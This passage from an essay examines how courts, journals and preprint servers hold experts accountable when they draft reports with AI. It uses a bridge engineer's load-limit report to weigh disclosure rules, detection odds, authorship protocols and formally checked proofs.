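The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust* (2002), her Reith Lectures for the BBC, that targets and detailed record-keeping make professionals answer to regulators instead of the public they serve, and take time away from their work. She thought that more openness doesn't necessarily help, because people who expect publication may write more evasively and readers can't assess most of what is published, and that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. She wanted "intelligent accountability," in which professionals give an account of their work to people with the time and experience to judge it.

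Both warnings apply even more to AI drafting. A county might require engineers to keep a verification record for every AI-assisted report, with a note on each calculation. Faking such a record would have taken some effort in 1997, but an engineer can now have the model write one that is complete, tidy and specific to the bridge. Even honest engineers may start to focus on completing the record rather than checking the calculations, and Frost-Arnold's worry that monitoring weakens people's sense of duty applies here too.

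The warnings apply much less to audits of the work than to audits of paperwork. But suppose, using the invented figures from earlier, that an engineer saves $2,000 by not checking a draft and loses $50,000 if exposed, so she will check if the chance of exposure is above 4%. The county picks one report in twenty and has another engineer do a new inspection of the bridge. He will expose her only if her limit is wrong. If 4% of unchecked drafts are wrong, her chance of exposure is 5% of 4%, or 0.2%, so she has no reason to change her habits.

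Suppose instead that he spends an hour asking her to explain the report, with her notebook open on the table. He can then find out that she did not check, even when the limit happens to be right. If this exposes nine careless signers in ten, her chance of exposure is 4.5%, and she is better off doing the work. This is more or less what O'Neill had in mind. It costs less than a new inspection, and she could not get through it with a record written by a model. But the margin is small. If a well-prepared engineer can bluff her way through one hour in four, her chance of exposure falls to 3.75%, and the county would have to question more than one engineer in twenty.

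## Rules now being written for experts who use AI

Judges have gone furthest in writing rules for experts who draft with AI, unsurprisingly, since courts have long questioned experts about their reports. Scientific journals and preprint servers, the websites where researchers post papers before peer review, also have rules. None of these rules applies to the engineer's report to the town council. A court's rules would apply to her only if someone sued over the bridge and she wrote a report for the case.

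### Asking the judge first

The Supreme Court of New South Wales has one of the strictest rules. Since 3 February 2025, an expert witness there may not use generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report without the court's permission. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts the Supreme Court's rule and reproduces its 28 January 2025 version.

If the bridge engineer were an expert witness in Sydney, she would have to tell the judge what she wanted the model to do, which program and version she would use, how private it was, what the benefit would be and which documents she would upload. If the judge agreed, she would have to mark the parts of her report that drew on the model's output. She would also have to attach a record of how she had used it, including her prompts, unless the judge excused her because the record was too long or unnecessary.

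The attached record is probably the most useful part for a layperson. Jurors in the Watson Grinding trial saw the engineer's prompts only because the opposing lawyers became suspicious. An expert in New South Wales has to submit her prompts with her report, and she knows this before she writes them. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) reports that English judges saw a similar advantage in a criminal case where a witness had used AI to prepare for cross-examination, because the jury could see all of the coaching, which usually happens in private.

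The rule exempts technology that only corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes, translates or formats. This roughly matches the difference between polishing and composing, but a chatbot asked to tidy a paragraph can also change the claims in it. Search engines are exempt if they only list websites. Google now often puts an AI-written answer above the list, so that exemption covers less than its drafters probably intended.

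According to By Lawyers, a legal publisher, the state also amended its civil procedure rules to match, including the rule on experts' reports. Neilson (2024) reported in *'Not a substitute'* that lawyers who used AI in affidavits, witness statements or other evidence could face contempt proceedings and would lose the material. Chief Justice Andrew Bell said the court wanted to keep inaccuracies and "laziness" out of the profession. This concern is mainly about competence, and the rule is based on the requirement that an expert state her own opinion and the reasoning behind it.

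A judge who grants leave has only the engineer's plan to rely on, and usually knows no more about steel than the councillors do. He can't tell whether she will read the draft. The rule therefore works mostly by making AI drafting rare and giving the other side plenty to ask about when it happens.

The rule may change. In November 2025 Chief Justice Bell invited lawyers to comment on it in his *Statement regarding use of Gen AI* (2025). The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of Australian court guidance current to 9 June 2026, still marked it as under review. Bell did not sound eager to loosen it much. Lawyers Weekly's *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive GenAI rule* quotes him as "unapologetic" about being more cautious than other courts, though he accepted that better technology might meet some of his concerns. In Queensland,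 according to an announcement about the *Amended Supreme Court Practice Direction 14 of 2024*, experts in criminal cases only have to disclose that they used generative AI to form or express their opinions.

### Declaring it afterwards

England and Wales also seem likely to require experts to disclose their use of AI rather than get permission for it. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, proposed in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* that experts explain any use of AI beyond administrative tasks such as transcription, and name the tools. The final report, in October, narrowed this proposal. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, an expert would have to make a declaration only where AI had "generated or influenced" the substance of her report, and would have to give enough detail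 for others to test the evidence.

The interim report warns that naming the tool might make readers think responsibility had moved from the person to the program. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped to lead the work, now expects that experts will have to name the tool only in exceptional cases. She thinks they may have to describe their method and confirm that AI was suitable for the purpose.

The recommendations do not bind anyone until the committee that writes the civil procedure rules adopts them. At a conference in November 2026, Smith told experts to start disclosing their use of AI anyway, and warned them to expect searching questions in cross-examination if they did not. She described the main risk as "the erosion of independent judgment" (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). Judges can already act on this risk. So also describes a 2026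 family case in which a social worker, appointed as an independent expert, used Microsoft Copilot to produce assessments of a parent and of relatives who might care for a child. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give the work much weight.

Some English experts use these tools. The interim report cites a 2025 survey in which 20% of 525 expert witnesses said they had used AI in that role. An expert may also sign AI text without knowing it. *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses*, by the law firm Kennedys, advises experts to consider whether members of their teams have used AI. An engineer whose assistant used AI to draft the section on cracks could truthfully declare that she had used no AI herself.

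Under the English proposals, lawyers would not have to declare AI use in their written arguments as long as one of them takes professional responsibility, which is the sign-off view. Ordinary witnesses would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) explains that the working group wanted witnesses to give evidence in their own words. Experts could rely on AI if they explained how they used it.

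These differences make sense because a judge can assess a legal argument whoever wrote it, while an eyewitness's account is valuable for what she saw and remembers, and a model can't add to that. An expert's report contains both argument and firsthand observation, along with inferences that the judge can't assess and that a model may have made.

In the United States, judges have written rules mostly for lawyers. In the federal courts of northern Texas, a lawyer who drafts a brief with generative AI must say so on its first page. The interim English report also quotes an order by José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requiring lawyers to identify the tool and the passages it wrote, and to certify that every citation is accurate.

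The main proposal on evidence is Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025. A party who offers a machine's output without an expert to present it would have to meet the test that already applies to experts, by showing that the output rests on sufficient facts and on a reliable method, reliably applied to the case. This is close to the accuracy view, because no human witness has to understand the answer. The rule would do little about the engineer who signs a model's draft, because her report is already subject to that test, which Valkenburg failed.

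### Journals and preprint servers

Journals mostly want a person to be answerable for each paper. *GenAI and the Future of Research Writing* describes a broad consensus among academic publishers, in line with the Committee on Publication Ethics, that an AI tool cannot be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. Most journals let authors use AI if they declare it, but He and Bu found that hardly any authors declare it. An editor who wants to know whether an author understood the draft has to rely on the referees.

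Preprint servers have no referees. The largest, arXiv, carries papers in physics, mathematics, computer science and several other fields, and its volunteer moderators do little more than screen them. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for researchers who submit "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work that passes for research, as Cole (2026) reported for 404 Media. The ban relies on deterrence, since losing arXiv for a year is a serious loss in fields where people read preprints first.

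Critics agreed with the aim but doubted that arXiv could carry it out. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) quotes one of them, Richardson, who said "the same concerns about scalability apply" to catching falsified or nonsensical papers. Even checking for invented references, the easiest slop to prove, would take a lot of work. arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026. By a rough calculation, if a moderator spent five minutes looking up a few references in each, the checks would take about 3,500 hours, or a month of full-time work for 22 people. They would still miss a paper whose references were real but whose argument nobody had read.

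Monthly submissions to arXiv had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects. On 1 October arXiv therefore limited each submitter to two papers a month, a limit it can enforce automatically. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls this a stopgap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives the October total, which was about 4% higher than September's. One month can't show what the total would have been without the cap.

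The cap stops the scholar who sends out three articles a week, but it won't reduce the total much if most papers come from people who each post one or two a month. Because it applies to each submitter, five people working together can still post ten papers a month. Its best effect may be to make authors more selective, since someone with two places a month has a reason to keep them for her best work, whereas before she lost nothing by posting another thin paper. However, a careful mathematician with three good results in a month has to wait to post the third.

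After record submissions and a large volume of slop, SocArXiv, a smaller server for social science, began requiring authors to link an ORCID account, a permanent identifier for researchers. In November 2025 it also stopped taking most new papers about AI for about three months. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to relieve moderators and give a committee time to write a policy. In an earlier post, Cohen described the contest with AI-made submissions as an arms race. The ORCID requirement helps moderators see who has posted nonsense before, but it doesn't help them judge the paper itself.

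The table compares the main rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | What it requires | Whom it binds | How officials enforce it | Norm it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales practice note | Leave before AI drafts any of an expert report, then marked passages and a record of prompts | Experts in the Supreme Court and the courts that adopted its note | Judges can refuse the evidence | Competence |
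| English proposal | A declaration if AI generated or influenced the substance | Experts in civil cases, if the rule committee agrees | Cross-examination, and less weight for the report | Accountability |
| Proposed US Rule 707 | Proof that a machine's method is reliable | Parties who offer its output without an expert | Judges exclude the evidence | Reliability, in place of a person's competence |
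| Journals' policies | No AI authors, and a declaration of AI use | Authors | Editors, who mostly take authors' word | Accountability |
| arXiv's ban and cap | No AI slop, and two papers a month at most | People who submit papers | Moderators for the ban, an automatic limit for the cap | Stakes |

### What honest experts pay

All but the cap depend to some extent on experts admitting what they did, and admitting it can be expensive. The earlier condition for when signing unchecked pays can be adapted to show how much this matters. Let G be what an expert saves by having a model write the draft, and K what it costs her to follow the rule, while p and L are again the chance of exposure and the loss if it happens. If she cares only about money, hiding her use of AI pays when

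p × L < the smaller of K and G

An expert deciding whether to hide her use of AI compares hiding it with her best honest choice. If following the rule takes less effort than the model saves, her best honest choice is to use the model and comply. If it takes more, her best honest choice is to write the report by hand.

Suppose that a model saves her $3,000 and exposure would cost her $50,000. If an application for leave takes $4,000 of lawyers' time, no honest expert will apply, and a dishonest one will use the model secretly if she thinks the chance of exposure is below 6%. If the court asks instead for a declaration that costs her $200 to write, hiding pays only when the chance is below 0.4%. The lighter rule is much easier to enforce, because honesty is cheap. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.)

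But a declaration can also lose future work for an expert. Schilke and Reimann found that people trust someone less after learning that she used AI. If she loses $1,500 this way, K rises to $1,700, and hiding her use of AI pays as long as the chance of being caught is below 3.4%. A judge could lower K by counting a full and frank declaration in her favour, but opposing lawyers will quote it against her.

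Getting leave also takes time. Both sides may want to argue about the application, and an expert who needs to change programs halfway through may have to go back to the judge. The Civil Justice Council thought declarations could cause delay as well. In its interim report, it worried that a statement about AI in lawyers' documents would raise more questions for the court, at a time when AI is becoming part of so many ordinary tools that people may not be able to say when they used it.

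A vague rule makes this worse. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research could count as AI "influencing" evidence. An engineer who reads an AI summary of a steel standard before the standard itself has probably been influenced by it. If she declares that, soon every expert will have to declare something similar, and judges will learn little from the declarations. If she leaves it out, an opponent may accuse her of hiding it. The four questions of the answerability test would work better as a form. An expert could give a judge a useful answer in one line: "I took the readings, the model did the calculation, and I worked through it by hand."

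### Showing that a text is tied to its author's thinking

The philosopher Eli Alshanetsky objected to Schwitzgebel that journals can't require human writing without a public way to verify it. He had already been working on a way to verify authorship. *An AI Authorship Protocol Aims to Sharpen a Sometimes-Fuzzy Line* (2025) describes a protocol he is testing in his own classes, which aims to keep students' writing connected to their thinking while letting them use AI. He fears that a polished essay no longer shows that the student did the thinking, which would make the grade and eventually the diploma hollow.

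He sees education as a testing ground for fields such as law, medicine and journalism, where people also need to know that a person's judgement guided the work. In a version of the article titled *This AI authorship protocol aims to keep humans connected to thinking*, he argues that even when AI did only a little, an outsider may not know if the professional directed the work "or merely wrote a few prompts". He thinks this removes accountability, meaning that people and institutions can no longer answer for what they certify.

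Under Alshanetsky's protocol, experts could sign a model's words if the thinking behind them was their own, whereas Schwitzgebel wanted the words themselves to come from the expert. The protocol also avoids some of the unfairness Schwitzgebel complained of, because a newcomer unknown to editors could pass the same test as a famous professor.

Extending the protocol from students to engineers would be harder. A teacher sets the question, knows the subject and sees the same students every week. The councillors have one report and cannot tell a good answer about riveted steel from a bad one. Someone competent would have to run the protocol for them, and they would have to trust that person, much as they now trust the licensing board. That may still be an improvement, because the protocol could show that the engineer had thought about this particular load, which her licence does not.

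The evidence must also be hard to fake, which rules out a log that the engineer writes afterwards. Records that build up while she works are better, and live questions are probably better still. Both take time, though, and the records may feel to her like surveillance.

T. V. Rodrigues offers a standard that such a protocol might test for. *Who Is the True Author When Writing with AI?*, by robingood, quotes Rodrigues's "Apt Curation Model", which applies the philosopher Ernest Sosa's account of knowledge to writing with AI. Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot, which is "apt" only if it hits the target because it was skilful. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, it hits by luck, so it is not apt. Rodrigues thinks a person can likewise be the author of sentences she did not write if the text succeeds because of her competence in designing it, refining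 it in dialogue with the model, verifying it and putting it together.

By this standard, the engineer who replaced the average thickness with the worst reading is the author of her load limit, while the one who signed a correct figure she couldn't follow is not. On the accuracy view, their reports are equally good, and for this bridge they are. Rodrigues's standard explains why the first engineer is the better choice for the next bridge. But the councillors can't use it to tell which of the two they have hired, and Alshanetsky is trying to solve that problem.

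### Proofs that need no trusted author

In mathematics, readers can do without these rules when a program can check the proof. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard it is to calculate certain expressions. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, discusses them in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs, so a mathematician can accept the result without knowing who wrote the argument.

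A Lean proof sets out its definitions, its statement and every step of the argument in a precise formal language. A small core of the Lean program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and what came before, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result is the same whether a professor, a student or a language model supplied the steps, and whether or not anyone understands how they were found. Schwitzgebel's readers look at the origin of a text because they can't fully assess the text itself, but once the kernel has checked a Lean proof, its origin gives no further evidence about whether it is valid.

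People still have to trust that the kernel works and that the computer ran it correctly. But the kernel is short enough for experts to read, and other programs can check the same proof again. Because every proof uses the same kernel, mathematicians can examine it thoroughly once and then rely on it for proofs by thousands of strangers, whereas a referee has to start afresh with each paper.

The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. The VP ≠ VNP result concerns the permanent of a matrix, a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc, while the better-known determinant is ad − bc. Larger grids have many more terms, and the permanent adds them all while the determinant subtracts some. Computers can calculate the determinant in a number of steps that grows no faster than a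 fixed power of the grid's size. The theorem states that no fixed power is enough for the permanent.

Suppose the formal statement mistakenly ruled out only methods taking at most n² steps for a grid of size n. Lean would still accept a correct proof of this far weaker claim. Small conventions can also cause errors. For example, if a statement treats 7 and 2 as whole numbers, Lean's division gives 3, not 3.5. So somebody who knows the subject has to read the definitions and the final statement, and check that the proof doesn't assume an extra axiom. That is usually a small part of the whole, and the only part that requires an expert. Having two proofs helps a little, because a mathematician can compare their formal statements, but both could contain the same misunderstanding.

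Mathematicians still have to decide for themselves which theorems are worth proving, what a proof teaches them and who deserves credit for the ideas, though these judgments don't affect whether a theorem is true.

Most expert advice has no such checker because it depends on facts about the world. An engineer could write part of her bridge report in Lean, stating that if the thinnest plate measures 9 millimetres, the steel has at least a certain strength and this formula applies to riveted girders, then the bridge can carry 18 tonnes. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows, but it could not check whether the plate measured 9 millimetres, whether the formula suits the bridge or whether she had forgotten fatigue. The calculation by the model that copied 12 millimetres from a notebook containing 9 would pass, and so would the one by the model that used the average thickness, because the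 arithmetic in both was correct.

Other parts of the report can't be formalized at all. The advice to "inspect the cracks again within two years" depends on how much risk the town should accept, which can't be derived from axioms. A doctor's advice on whether an 85-year-old should have an operation is similar. Even when a claim is precise, someone has to check it by direct observation.

A load test is the nearest thing to a proof checker for a bridge. Engineers close the road, park lorries on the deck until the weight exceeds the proposed limit by a safe margin, and measure how far the steel bends and whether it springs back. The result supports or refutes the 18-tonne limit regardless of who wrote the report. But a load test costs far more than running Lean, and it shows only what the bridge could carry that day, so someone would still have to judge how many more years of lorries the steel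 can take.
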